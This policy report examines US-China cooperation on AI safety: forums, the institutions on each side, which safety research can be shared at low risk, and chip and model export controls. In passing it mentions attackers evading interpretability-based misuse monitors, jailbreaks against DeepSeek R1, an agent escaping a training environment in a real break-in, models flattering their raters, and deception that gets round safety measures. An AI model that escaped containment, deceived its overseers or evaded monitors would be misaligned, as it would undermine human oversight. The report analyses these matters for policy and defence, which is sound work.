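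Access to AI systems can create mistrust even when neither side intends to spy. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* reports that Chinese researchers have argued they can't properly assess a system they can't use. In Washington, that sounds like a demand for American technology. But the more closely American companies work with their government on safety, the more Beijing sees them as part of the national security state.

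Chinese analysts also doubt that American promises will last. Congress or the next president could abandon an agreement, and some fear that Washington would then use China's concessions as evidence that China had failed to comply. The AI dialogue has already lapsed once after an American election, so this worry has some basis. Americans can make a similar complaint about China, which suspended arms control consultations in 2024.

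Xiao Qian, the deputy director of Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, makes a milder version of the case in *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters* (2026). Xiao argues that if each side treats every advance in AI as a loss for the other, safety work becomes politically hardest when the two countries need it most. In September Xiao also criticized Washington for seeking to discuss shared risks while expanding sanctions, and Beijing for seeking technical discussions without saying what about. Xiao asked both sides not to impose new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a round of talks. Five days after that article appeared, American agencies accused six Chinese companies of distillation, but the New York meeting still went ahead twelve days later. Beijing evidently will attend talks without a quiet period beforehand, although the episode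 may help explain why it said so little afterwards.

### Why Beijing prefers forums open to all

China would rather write global AI rules in larger forums than in bilateral talks with the United States. Besides the UN, its main forum is the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Representatives of 29 countries signed WAICO's founding agreement on July 16, 2026, in Shanghai, where it will be based. The members include Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan and Russia, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). The signatories promise to make AI beneficial, safe and fair, but Xinhua mentions no power for WAICO to test models or limit them.

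Xi described the organisation at its launch as a response to the Global South, or developing countries. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, told the launch that "every nation needs a seat at the table". Many poorer countries want computing power, training and cheap models more than rules about superhuman AI, and Chinese open-weight models are an obvious thing for Beijing to offer them. An open forum therefore gives Beijing an audience that shares its priorities and has some reason to be grateful to it.

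China also has reason to dislike being left out. A few months after the Geneva talks, the United States held a meeting of national AI safety institutes in San Francisco and did not invite China. Qing Yuan condemns such "small circles". A bilateral arrangement would at least include China, but some Chinese analysts worry that a "G2", in which two powers settle matters for everyone, would undermine China's claim to represent developing countries.

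Beijing is not alone in arguing for wider forums. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge co-wrote *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2025), a report for the Chinese-based World Internet Conference that proposed a system centred on the UN. The report fairly points out that an AI accident can harm countries with no say in the technology. It also criticises export controls as zero-sum, in line with Chinese policy. Some Americans see WAICO mainly as a reply to Pax Silica, a State Department initiative to secure the supply chain for American data centres.

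China will therefore probably discuss some issues bilaterally and leave others to wider talks. Chinese officials can discuss emergencies and testing methods with the United States without embarrassment, because only a few countries build frontier models. They will probably resist anything that looks like a global standard agreed by two governments. Kratsios has also warned that the dialogue must not drift towards global governance, though for opposite reasons. Zhou Bo, a colleague of Xiao's at Tsinghua, said in China Daily's *Experts see scope for China-US cooperation on AI risks* (2026) that progress between the two countries could serve as an example for wider talks.

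### Who could carry out an agreement?

Even if Beijing wants more than a calmer relationship, American negotiators would have trouble finding a Chinese counterpart who could deliver it, and Chinese negotiators would have the same trouble in Washington. Asia Society calls this the "expertise-authority gap" because, in both countries, the people who know how to test AI models are not the people who make policy.

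| Task | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Test frontier models | Shanghai AI Lab and a few other institutes, with no power over companies | CAISI, through voluntary agreements with companies, and the Energy Department for nuclear risks |
| Decide what is too dangerous | Nobody with clear authority, though the 2025 framework grades risks | Security agencies with CAISI, for hacking only and in secret |
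| Hold back a model | The CAC, through registration | No agency with a general power to do so |
| Negotiate | The foreign and commerce ministries and He Lifeng | The Treasury, under Bessent |
| Make the other agencies comply | Xi and the top Party leadership | The president |

The China AI Safety and Development Association, a network of existing institutes that appeared in February 2025, looks like the obvious Chinese partner for CAISI, but it doesn't test anything itself. One member with real expertise, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, is on an American trade blacklist, so its presence would be awkward.

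The Foreign Ministry can speak for China abroad but can't give orders to the cyberspace regulator (CAC), the planning agency or the army. Vice-premier He Lifeng ranks much higher, but he handles finance and trade. Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff, sits above the CAC and helps run the Party's national security commission. Warnings about AI probably reach Xi through officials like Cai, whom Americans may never meet.

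The American side is no better organized. An executive order of June 2026 lets developers voluntarily give the government up to 30 days to examine a powerful model before release. The threshold for "powerful" is classified, so American delegates could not tell their Chinese counterparts what it is. CAISI lost its new director in April, four days into the job, when the White House objected to his past work for Anthropic. In June, officials reportedly told CAISI to pause publication of its evaluations.

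Even a simple agreement between the leaders could fail if no agency can carry it out. Trump and Xi might declare that neither country should release a model that gives real help in making a pathogen. Specialists from CAISI and Shanghai AI Lab could discuss how to recognise such a model, but neither institution could stop its release. Bessent and He could sign a text but could not judge whether a particular model broke it. In China, the CAC might refuse to register the model, though its expertise is in information control. In Washington, officials would have to persuade the company not to release it or improvise with another law, as they did in June when they used export rules against Anthropic's models. Asia Society concludes that an endorsement from the leaders produces "a channel rather than a process" when no agencies are able to follow it up.

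This explanation has limits. Asia Society blames the end of the Geneva talks mainly on the generalists who ran them, but an administration that mocked AI safety would probably have dropped the talks whoever attended. The June order against Anthropic also shows that a determined government can act quickly with borrowed powers. Fragmented bureaucracies are a bigger obstacle to technical exchange than to quick action, because technical exchange needs the same people to keep meeting for years.

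Chinese scholars recognise the problem and have suggested modest changes. Xiao proposes a joint technical working group that meets regularly, and Sun Chenghao wants officials and technical experts in the same discussions. Asia Society expects a layered arrangement to take at least one or two years to emerge, and hopes the talks will push Beijing to concentrate its testing in fewer, stronger institutions. Asia Society also suggests watching whether China's delegation includes Zeng Yi, who runs a safety institute in Beijing and has advised the UN. A delegation without anyone like Zeng could still improve relations, but it would struggle to discuss how to test a model.

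## Which kinds of AI safety work can be shared at low risk?

Even if both governments send people who can test AI models, someone has to decide what they may tell each other. In the most systematic attempt to sort the possibilities, Bucknall and colleagues asked what a country could lose by working with a rival on each kind of technical safety research. They concluded that verification methods and shared protocols are easier subjects for cooperation than infrastructure and evaluations.

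### Four risks and four areas

Bucknall and colleagues consider four risks:

- The work could advance AI everywhere, including its dangerous abilities, because some safety techniques also improve a model's performance.
- It could advance the rival in particular, through the results or through the knowledge and equipment the rival gets for the project.
- It could expose secrets about other strategic technology. To estimate how much damage AI-assisted hackers could do to a country's power grid, for example, researchers need to know the grid's weaknesses.
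- It could give a hostile partner an opening for sabotage, such as a chance to hide a backdoor (a secret way in) in software that both sides use.

A discovery that improves every company's models equally does not change the gap between the two countries, although the leading country may still wish it had kept the discovery to itself. Advice that only the trailing country needed would narrow the gap.

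Verification methods check a claim about an AI system or the resources behind it, such as how much computing power a company used to train a model. Verification differs from evaluation because it starts from a claim. For example, a researcher who has a model and a dataset might check whether the developer trained the model on that dataset. Protocols are written procedures, including the frameworks in which companies set out what they will do as their models become more dangerous. Infrastructure means shared tools for safety research, from software to a jointly owned computing cluster.

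Bucknall and colleagues give each combination of area and risk a rating, with these reasons:

| Area | Advances AI everywhere | Advances the rival | Exposes secrets | Gives an opening for sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal: it checks claims without improving models | Minimal: the sides can agree beforehand which facts to check | Minimal to moderate: some methods require details of hardware | Minimal to moderate: a partner could hide a backdoor |
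| Protocols | Minimal: they record existing knowledge | Minimal: they can cover only what both sides know | Minimal: they can leave out security matters | Minimal: nobody handles an AI system, though countries sometimes bend standards to their own advantage |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate: general tools also help ordinary AI research | Minimal to moderate: the rival could use the tools, but its partners might notice | Moderate: new systems may build on existing national ones | Moderate: a partner could misuse computing power or plant a backdoor |
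| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate: testers find ways to get more out of a model | Minimal to moderate: the rival learns those techniques | Moderate: tests on weapons or hacking need specialist knowledge | Minimal to moderate: a joint test may give access to a model |

None of the four areas is rated higher than moderate risk, so they differ less than the labels "safe" and "unsafe" would suggest. Bucknall and colleagues do not advise against work on infrastructure or evaluations.

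### Why verification and protocols come out easier

Verification gets low risk ratings mainly because the two sides can agree in advance on what it will reveal. Under the Open Skies Treaty, countries flew unarmed surveillance planes over each other's territory. The planes could carry only certified sensors with an agreed resolution, so the host country knew how much its visitors would see. A check on AI could similarly confirm that a company had kept a training run below an agreed amount of computing power, without revealing anything else about the model.

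Designing such checks together also makes each side more likely to trust them. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union worked together on ways to verify limits on nuclear tests, which helped them make progress on arms control.

Protocols get the lowest risk ratings because they mostly contain common knowledge. Two governments can agree on the headings of an incident report without learning anything about each other's models. The main danger is political, because governments and companies have sometimes used international standards to favour their own industries. Bucknall and colleagues cite Chinese-backed telecommunications standards as an example, but they consider such misuse by China the exception.

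### What the ratings leave out

The ratings are expert judgement. Bucknall and colleagues reasoned through each combination rather than measuring what leaked from past projects. All twenty-two authors work at institutions in Europe or North America, and a Chinese team might have worried about different things, such as American inspectors.

Some Chinese specialists accept the general idea that some AI safety work can be shared. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, which had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, also lists certain verification methods, risk-management standards and evaluations as "areas of mutual interest". Xue Lan and Zhou Bowen sat on its steering committee, and staff from Alibaba and Huawei contributed. But the list comes from Bucknall and colleagues, and at least four people worked on both documents, so the Consensus adds little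 independent evidence that the ratings are right.

Bucknall and colleagues also did not try to assess benefits, so a low risk rating doesn't mean an exchange is worthwhile. Protocols are safe to share partly because they transfer so little, and two delegations could spend a year agreeing on definitions without making any model safer. A government deciding whether to share something needs an estimate of the safety gain as well as the risk.

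Verification has its own risks. Suppose the two countries jointly write software that reports how much computing power each company uses. If one country hides a flaw that makes the software underreport, it can break an agreed limit while appearing to comply. The other country might then be worse off than with no agreement, because it would have stopped looking elsewhere for signs of cheating. Bucknall and colleagues suggest publishing the code and paying outsiders to find flaws in it.

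Inspections create another risk, because an inspector who visits a data centre to count chips may also learn which chips they are, how guards protect the building and where its weaknesses lie. The low ratings apply to research on verification methods, which specialists can do in a seminar room. Using those methods inside a rival's data centre is riskier, and this is what the Chinese experts who fear espionage object to. Some proposed monitoring devices would reduce the danger because they do not need details of the chips.

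A single rating for each area also hides large differences within it. Evaluations can test whether a model invents facts or whether it can help make a pathogen. Protocols include both reporting forms and standards for protecting models from theft. The harder cases therefore need separate treatment.

### Techniques that also improve models

Training from human feedback is the standard example of a dual-use safety technique. People rate a model's answers, and the developer trains the model to give more answers like the ones they rated highly. This helps stop the model from giving dangerous advice, but it also makes the model much more useful. RAND says a developer can use the technique to teach a model Communist Party ideology as easily as respect for freedom.

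The main risks of sharing work on training models with human ratings are advancing AI everywhere and advancing the rival. But researchers published the basic method in 2017 and Chinese companies already use it, so refusing to discuss it in general terms would protect nothing. The two sides could compare known failures, such as models that learn to flatter the people rating them. American companies should withhold the ratings themselves, their instructions to raters and any unpublished way to get more improvement from each rating. *Topics for track IIs* (Guest and Williams, 2024), a guide to unofficial dialogue, lists the details of better feedback methods among the insights that reduce risk but also spread capability.

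Interpretability researchers try to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings. Engineers hope to use their findings to detect, for example, when a model is deceiving them. RAND reports that in a few cases these findings have also inspired more efficient model designs. These designs are no safer, but they help developers who are short of advanced chips, as Chinese companies are because of American export controls.

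Interpretability can help attackers too. If a company monitors certain signals inside a model to detect misuse, an attacker who knows which ones can write requests that don't trigger them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, recommends careful disclosure and testing safeguards against attackers who have full knowledge of them. It does not cite the danger as a reason to restrict the research itself.

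The two sides could therefore discuss published methods or study an open-weight model that both can already download. They should withhold the signals that protect a particular model in use, along with unpublished findings that would make models cheaper to train or run. *America and China Can Make AI Safer* (Knight and Singer, 2026) proposes a stricter rule that would exclude from dialogue any approach that requires access to a model's inner workings. That rule makes sense for closed American models, but less so for open-weight models, whose inner workings anyone can examine.

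### Tests for biological and cyber capabilities

To find out what a model can do, testers try better prompts, extra training and outside tools until it performs as well as it can, a process called elicitation. If they asked a dangerous question once and accepted a refusal, they would learn little about what a determined criminal could get. Elicitation is often the most sensitive part of a test because the same techniques make the model better at the task. In a harmless example from Bucknall and colleagues, telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its results on many tasks, and some developers have since built the instruction into their products.

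The questions in a test can be sensitive as well. A good set of questions about pathogens contains expert knowledge of pathogens. A graded set of hacking tasks lets a developer measure progress, and RAND warns that the developer could use it to train a model to hack. Guest and Williams point out that even a general remark about testing can be revealing, because if Americans describe a problem that arises only with very capable models, their counterparts can infer that they have such a model.

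Knight and Singer propose that the two countries discuss how to run the tests but not what the tests contain. One of their examples is the "wet-lab" study, which measures whether people carry out dangerous laboratory work faster or more accurately with help from an AI model than with published literature. The two sides could discuss how to secure the laboratory and which harmless experiments can stand in for dangerous ones. They would keep the prompts and specialist knowledge secret, as in Singer's May 2026 proposal.

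Tests for hacking ability could follow the same rule. Specialists could compare ways to score partly successful attacks and ways to isolate a test environment from the internet, which the break-ins of July 2026 made urgent. They should withhold the tasks, the prompts and any unpatched software flaws.

Guest and Williams would share technical details for tests of "evasive" abilities, such as a model's ability to copy itself onto a computer that its developer doesn't control, but not for tests of "offensive" abilities, such as knowledge of how to build biological weapons. They reason that a government would struggle to use a model that escapes all human control as a weapon against a particular country.

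They also concede that tests of self-copying could help people build better AI agents in general. That concession matters more now than in 2024, because the Hugging Face break-in began with an escape from a training environment. A good test of whether an agent can escape is therefore now partly a test of whether it can hack. The distinction between evasive and offensive abilities is still useful for simple tests, but it no longer separates safe technical details from dangerous ones.

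### Standards for protecting model weights

A thief who copies a model's weights, or trained parameters, has the whole model. Both countries have an interest in keeping the weights of dangerous unreleased models away from criminals and terrorists. But American companies also have to protect their weights from foreign governments, including China's, so discussing defences with China could help a likely attacker.

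Bucknall and colleagues place this subject under protocols, the area with the lowest ratings, but treat it more cautiously than those ratings imply. They think the two sides could develop general standards, such as specifications for tamper-resistant hardware or ways for an outsider to confirm, without seeing the weights, that a company protects them suitably. Countries already cooperate on international encryption standards and build their own secure systems to meet them. Each company should withhold its actual defences, the results of its security audits and any weaknesses it has found.

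The benefit would also be limited because most leading Chinese models are released with open weights, which leaves nothing to steal after release. Shared standards would help mainly in the weeks or months before release, or with Chinese models whose developers do not publish the weights.

### Labels for AI-generated content

Labels for AI-generated content are among the easier technical subjects to cooperate on. A developer can hide a machine-readable watermark in a picture or recording, or attach a signed record of how it was made. If the two countries agreed on formats, a website in one could recognise a fake video from the other. Sheehan thinks Americans could learn from China's labelling system, and Chinese officials already worry about fake videos of their leaders.

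Officials could exchange formats, error rates and lessons from dealing with companies that fail to comply. They should withhold the secret keys that sign genuine records, and any details of a detector that would help a forger remove or imitate a watermark. A label that identifies the user who made a video could also help the Chinese police find a critic of the government, a risk that none of the four categories quite covers. Guest and Williams raise the same concern about tools against misuse in general, because the two governments disagree about what misuse is. American officials could limit the work to labels that show only that AI made the content.

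### A shared definition of an AI incident

A common definition of an AI incident would reveal almost nothing by itself, and the incident channel needs one. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), a commentary from a Geneva security policy centre, suggests a definition that would cover:

- theft of model weights;
- autonomous cyberattacks that cause harm;
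- failure of biological safeguards;
- deception that gets round safety measures;
- behaviour outside intended limits;
- significant loss of control.

The break-in at Hugging Face would clearly count as an incident. But "behaviour outside intended limits" could also cover a chatbot that insults a customer, so the definition would need a measure of severity. Weight theft would be difficult to report because the American company may suspect a Chinese agency, and Washington would hardly want to tell Beijing how much it knew. The two governments could agree that weight theft is an incident and still leave it out of their reports to each other.

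GCSP also recommends a reporting window of about 72 hours, the same as in New York's AI safety law. That may suit a company's report to its regulator, but it is too slow for a warning about an agent that is still breaking into computers. The two governments would need a shorter deadline for active incidents.

The United States and China could safely exchange reporting categories, a severity scale and a blank reporting form. In actual reports, they should withhold details that reveal what an unreleased model can do. They should also withhold unrepaired software flaws, unless the other side needs the information to defend itself.

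### Where the lists of topics conflict

Other writers have drawn up their own lists, mostly by asking what the two sides should discuss. Guest and Williams wrote theirs for unofficial dialogue and tried to find topics that would not spread dangerous technology or reveal secrets about how advanced a country's AI is.

| List | Would discuss | Would leave out |
|---|---|---|
| RAND | Risk-management frameworks, red lines, incident reporting, how to run a safety institute | Technical safety methods, as the safer course |
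| MacCarthy and Schonander | Tests and safeguards for hacking, for biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, and for errors that could damage infrastructure | Export controls, pressure to restrict open-weight models, Chinese access to American models |
| Knight and Singer | How to organise tests, and safeguards outside the model, such as content filters | Exact prompting methods, specialist biological and chemical knowledge, model internals |
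| Guest and Williams | Governance, paths to catastrophe, safety methods that add little capability, tests for evasive abilities | Details of tests for offensive abilities, unpublished details of models |

All four lists allow for discussion of how to manage AI risks. They conflict most over tests for biological and hacking abilities, which MacCarthy and Schonander put near the top and RAND would rather avoid. A commentary on the website of Tsinghua University's centre for security and strategy (CISS) also calls AI-enabled hacking and biological misuse "logical starting points". *China US can compete and cooperate on AI* (2025), from the American technology think tank ITIF, supports joint research and red-team testing.

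RAND, like Guest and Williams, considers red lines a low-risk subject because they can be discussed without revealing technical details. MacCarthy and Schonander would still postpone discussing them until there is more trust. A subject can therefore pose little risk to national security but be too politically difficult for an early meeting.

The lists also differ on safeguards. MacCarthy and Schonander would discuss alignment, meaning methods that make a model do what people intend. RAND's first example of a dual-use technique, training from human feedback, is one of those methods. Guest and Williams look for narrower methods that improve safety without making a model much more useful:

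- keeping AI systems safe when they interact with one another;
- discouraging them from seeking money or influence they don't need;
- detecting unusual behaviour.

Interaction between AI systems is an especially good subject for cooperation because the systems may belong to owners in different countries, and no single owner can prevent every failure. Guest and Williams mention the 2010 "flash crash", in which trading programs reacting to one another contributed to a sudden fall in American share prices.

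Chinese models could be made safer. Knight and Singer cite US government research in which standard tricks for getting round safety rules drew harmful responses from DeepSeek's R1-0528, a 2025 model, 94 percent of the time, compared with 8 percent for similar American models. They prefer external safeguards, such as content filters, but anyone who runs an open-weight model like R1-0528 can leave the filter out.

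For open-weight models, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* identifies careful filtering of training data as the safeguard that is currently hardest to remove after release. The developer leaves dangerous material out, so the model never learns it. This happens long before deployment, so it falls outside what Knight and Singer would discuss. A complete list of the removed material would also be a guide to dangerous knowledge. The two sides could still compare the broad subjects they filter and how they check that the filter worked, which would do more to make Chinese open-weight models safer than any advice on external filters.

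### The most valuable tests are among the riskiest to share

Sheehan ranks tests for dangerous abilities among the most valuable things to exchange, and they have become more important since RAND and Guest and Williams wrote their lists. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, several developers report that their tests can no longer rule out a high risk of biological misuse of their models, and other developers are close to releasing similar ones with open weights. It warns that a major AI-assisted biological attack may be possible "within months or years".

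If a Chinese company releases a model for download and its testers have missed that it can help design a pathogen, nobody can recall the downloaded copies. Americans would be safer if the company had known about a better test. But describing that test to the company would also have been risky, because part of the description might help the company, or the Chinese military, build a model with the same ability.

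Knight and Singer's compromise of sharing how a test works but not its content reduces this conflict but doesn't remove it. Testers often underestimate a model because they haven't found the prompts or tools that bring out its full ability. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), the previous edition of the same document, names more reliable elicitation, the search for such prompts and tools, as a research priority. It also says that current tests can't rule out that a model has a given harmful ability. Americans would therefore withhold some of the techniques that Chinese testers need most.

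Sharing the elicitation technique may be the better choice when it is already fairly well known and missing a danger would cause very great harm. When the technique is new and works equally well for attack, Americans should describe only the general design of the test and accept that Chinese testers may miss something. Warning the Chinese company that ordinary tests have underestimated a certain danger would still give it a reason to look harder before release.

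Agreeing on which AI risks matter doesn't settle which safety work to share. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compared 44 American and Chinese government and company documents and found at least moderate overlap on every major category of risk except privacy. The documents date from April 2024 or earlier, before Trump returned to office, but they suggest that the two sides could easily agree on an agenda. Both worry about unreliable AI systems, for example. Both can also worry about biological weapons, but sharing that concern doesn't make it any safer to share a detailed test for that risk.

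### Practical safeguards

An American specialist might find that a model helps untrained people complete a dangerous laboratory task. She could tell her Chinese counterparts that a practical trial with novices revealed a danger that written questions had not, and explain how to recruit the novices and choose a harmless stand-in for the real experiment. She should not name the organism that worried her, share the prompts or report an unreleased model's scores. The Chinese side would know enough to build its own test, although that would take time.

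Two countries could also run secret tests with the same public software, such as Inspect, the British AI Security Institute's program for running evaluations. Bucknall and colleagues think such high-level tools probably reveal nothing sensitive about national systems. Each country could use its own questions and compare methods without exchanging the questions. Early experiments suggest that a secure computing environment can even keep test questions private while somebody else's model answers them.

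When material is safe for anyone to have, publishing it is often better than exchanging it privately, because the rival gains no special advantage and independent experts can look for errors and backdoors. Publication is the wrong choice for anything that would help terrorists, since they could read it too. GCSP expects governments to classify some evaluations while scientists standardise others for international use.

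American AI companies already have to decide how much to tell outside testers, and their practice offers a model for sharing work of intermediate risk. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) distinguishes minimal from substantial disclosure. At the minimal level, a company might name the subjects it excluded from its training data. At the substantial level, it would also estimate how much dual-use material got past its filters. Minimal disclosure could suit an official dialogue, but substantial disclosure would help an adversary judge where a model was weak. The paper also recommends redaction, non-disclosure agreements and strong security for testers who see sensitive reports. Redaction would work between rivals, but a non-disclosure agreement would do little because no court could enforce it against the Chinese government.

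Singer would have officials and AI companies apply these rules together before a meeting, but warns officials that the companies have their own interests. A company might call a fact sensitive because it is embarrassing, or approve a topic because discussing it would burden a competitor. Government specialists should therefore check the companies' advice and make the final decision. They would also have to apply export law, which restricts some exchanges even when they seem harmless.

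A review of the agenda can't prevent every leak. Guest and Williams note that participants sometimes reveal too much on purpose, hoping to build trust. The choice of subject can also reveal information. If Americans suddenly ask to discuss AI-designed pathogens, the Chinese delegation may conclude that an American model has become better at designing them. The two sides could reduce this problem by going through the same list of dangers at every meeting, whether or not anything has changed. Debriefing the American delegates afterwards would show what they had said and whether they had come home with an exaggerated idea of China's abilities.

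### Does "non-sensitive" describe a topic, a level of detail or a moment?

Whether safety work is sensitive depends mainly on the level of detail, and almost every subject in this debate has a version that is safe to discuss and another that is not. Biological testing is a sensitive subject, but advice on securing a test laboratory is fairly safe to share. Security for model weights seems like a routine matter of standards, but describing a particular company's defences is risky. A policy that sorted work by topic alone would forbid the laboratory advice and might allow someone to describe the company's defences.

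The topic still matters because it determines how much technical detail specialists can share before they reveal anything harmful. They can discuss labels for AI-generated pictures in great detail, but have to stop much earlier when the subject is pathogens.

The amount of detail that is safe to share also changes over time. Some secrets lose their value as others discover or publish them, as happened with the basic method of training models on human feedback. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) cites an assessment that Shanghai AI Lab's tests for frontier risks were already converging with American and British ones. Americans gain little by withholding the general design of tests that Chinese laboratories already use. Other information becomes more sensitive, as tests of whether AI can copy itself did once AI agents could break into real companies. Bucknall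 and colleagues point out that governments once regarded nuclear research as harmless too.

Whether information is too sensitive to share can also depend on whether a government has decided to disclose it. *The Closing Window* proposes that the two countries tell each other about the abilities of unreleased AI. Guest and Williams would treat it as a harmful leak if a delegate revealed this information without permission. The two positions are compatible, since Guest and Williams accept that governments may disclose such facts deliberately to reduce the fear of a surprise. They add that formal models give conflicting results on whether more disclosure makes a race more dangerous.

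A workable American rule would name the topic, limit how much detail delegates may give, and require officials to review both before each round of talks. New models appear every few months, so a list of non-sensitive subjects that officials approved in 2024 would be a poor guide to what delegates can safely say in December 2026.

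## Can military-relevant AI work be kept apart, and should it still be discussed?

Far more AI technology and knowledge passes between the two countries through chip sales, rented computers, joint research papers and foreign students than through official talks. To restrict this exchange, the United States controls items such as chips and AI models, blacklists particular companies and universities, and limits activities such as funding joint research or teaching a foreign colleague a controlled technology. Few of these rules apply only to military work, because officials can rarely tell in advance who will use an AI system.

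### Chips and rented computing power

The United States bans exports of its best AI chips to China, but since January 15, 2026 it has considered sales of the next tier down. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for chips such as Nvidia's H200. The bureau belongs to the Commerce Department and runs most export controls. It attaches several conditions:

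- American customers must not have to wait longer for the chip because of sales to China.
- Shipments to China may not exceed half the number of the same chips shipped to customers in the United States.
- An independent American laboratory must confirm the chip's performance before export.
- The buyer must screen its own customers, and the sale must not break separate rules against military users.

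According to AsiaOne, Bessent said in November that the H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy with a licence, and that Chinese companies had ordered few.

The conditions control how many chips leave the country much better than they control how people use them. The same H200 can train both a shopping assistant and a targeting system. American officials cannot see inside the Chinese data centre, so they depend on the buyer to turn military users away.

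Chinese companies could also rent American chips in other countries without the licence they would have needed to buy them. Tang (2026), in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*, notes that the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export controls to such rentals. The Bureau of Industry and Security issued a rule on remote access before the bill became law. Its *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) credits the rule to the National Security Council and the Treasury, whose secretary also leads the AI talks with China. The rule took effect on November 19, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen.

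Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains how the rule works. A seller needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides a large amount of computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent in China. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a score that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. An H200 chip scores nearly 16,000, so roughly 760 of them reach the threshold. Operators can't avoid the threshold by spreading a customer's work across linked sites. Because officials think smugglers could divert chips from Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, sales to those countries now also need licences, with an exception for many American-owned buyers.

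*Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) quotes a passage giving the bureau's stated aim, which is to make it harder for companies from "countries of concern" to train advanced models. That covers a Chinese hospital's supplier as well as a weapons institute. American chip policy therefore applies the term "military-relevant" almost as broadly as McGuire does.

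The rules also treat Chinese companies differently depending on where they want the chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) reminded exporters in May that they need a licence to send advanced chips to a Chinese company's operations abroad. Under the January policy, the bureau presumes it will refuse a licence if the company wants an H200 outside China, but decides case by case if the chip is going to China. A company might find it easier to get an H200 for Shanghai than for Singapore, although American officials would have a better chance of inspecting the one in Singapore. This difference has little to do with keeping chips away from the Chinese army, and may exist because the cap on shipments and the laboratory tests cover only direct exports to China.

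### The June order against Anthropic

The June 2026 order restricting foreign access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable was an attempt to control models in the same way as chips. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required a licence for access by any foreign person, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. An American company had reportedly warned officials that researchers could bypass the models' safeguards and use the models to find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them. Anthropic had no quick way to separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone.

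Lutnick relied partly on a rule against exports that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown thinks the reported hacking abilities gave that concern some factual basis, but considers the rule's use against every foreigner unprecedented. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) likewise notes that the order extended laws on transferring technology to the mere use of a model.

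The legal difficulty is whether answering a question counts as an export. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, the bureau advised companies that letting someone use software remotely was not an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that a user who sends a prompt never sees the model's weights or code, so Anthropic has not released its technology to that user. The government could reply that a rival can copy much of a model's ability through distillation. The essay responds that an engineer can also laboriously reconstruct an ordinary program's source code from the version that runs on a computer, yet the rules on sharing technology with foreigners inside the United States do not cover that version. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

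On June 26 Lutnick allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", according to a letter quoted by Fortune (2026). These partners were American organisations that operate or defend critical infrastructure. Four days later the department lifted the controls on both models (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on procedures for future models and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the order. If Mythos 5 was still limited to approved American users in mid-July, as MacCarthy and Schonander wrote, the limit probably came from this agreement, since the export order was no longer in force.

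The episode produced no general rule. Under Biden the bureau had created a control category for the weights of advanced AI models, but the Trump administration never enforced it and deleted it in the rule of November 2026. That rule is also legally safer than the June order because it controls the chips that go into a data centre instead of the act of renting them. The government can still restrict a model quickly by sending another letter to a particular company, but when it did so in June to keep a model from Chinese intelligence, it cut off Canadians and American customers.

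### Blacklisted companies and universities

The Commerce Department's Entity List names foreign organisations that cannot receive controlled American goods, software or technology without a licence. It includes all of the "Seven Sons of National Defence", Chinese universities with long-standing ties to the arms industry, among them Beihang University and the Harbin Institute of Technology. In January 2025 the department added Zhipu, now called Z.ai, but the company still released GLM-5.2, which American government testers examined in 2026.

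A listing restricts transfers but doesn't forbid contact. An American professor may meet a colleague from Beihang, and the two may write a paper together if the work uses no controlled technology. The list therefore limits joint research less than many readers would assume from the word "blacklist."

Ownership creates another gap in the restrictions. In September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security extended them to companies at least half owned by listed organisations, but it then suspended the change during a trade truce with China. *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025) suspended it for a year, and *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged the suspension to January 10, 2027. Until then, a military supplier's subsidiary can often still buy what its parent can't, unless officials have listed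 the subsidiary too.

The Pentagon keeps a separate list of "Chinese military companies", which mainly affects its own purchasing. In January 2025 it added Tencent, which owns the messaging service WeChat. Tencent called this a mistake. If a company like Tencent counts as military, a ban on working with military-linked companies would exclude a large part of China's AI industry, including people Americans might want in a safety dialogue.

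### Research funding and shared knowledge

Under the American "deemed export" rule, revealing controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States, even in conversation, can count as exporting it to that person's country. A chip company may therefore need a licence before it shows an engineer from Shanghai how to make its most advanced product.

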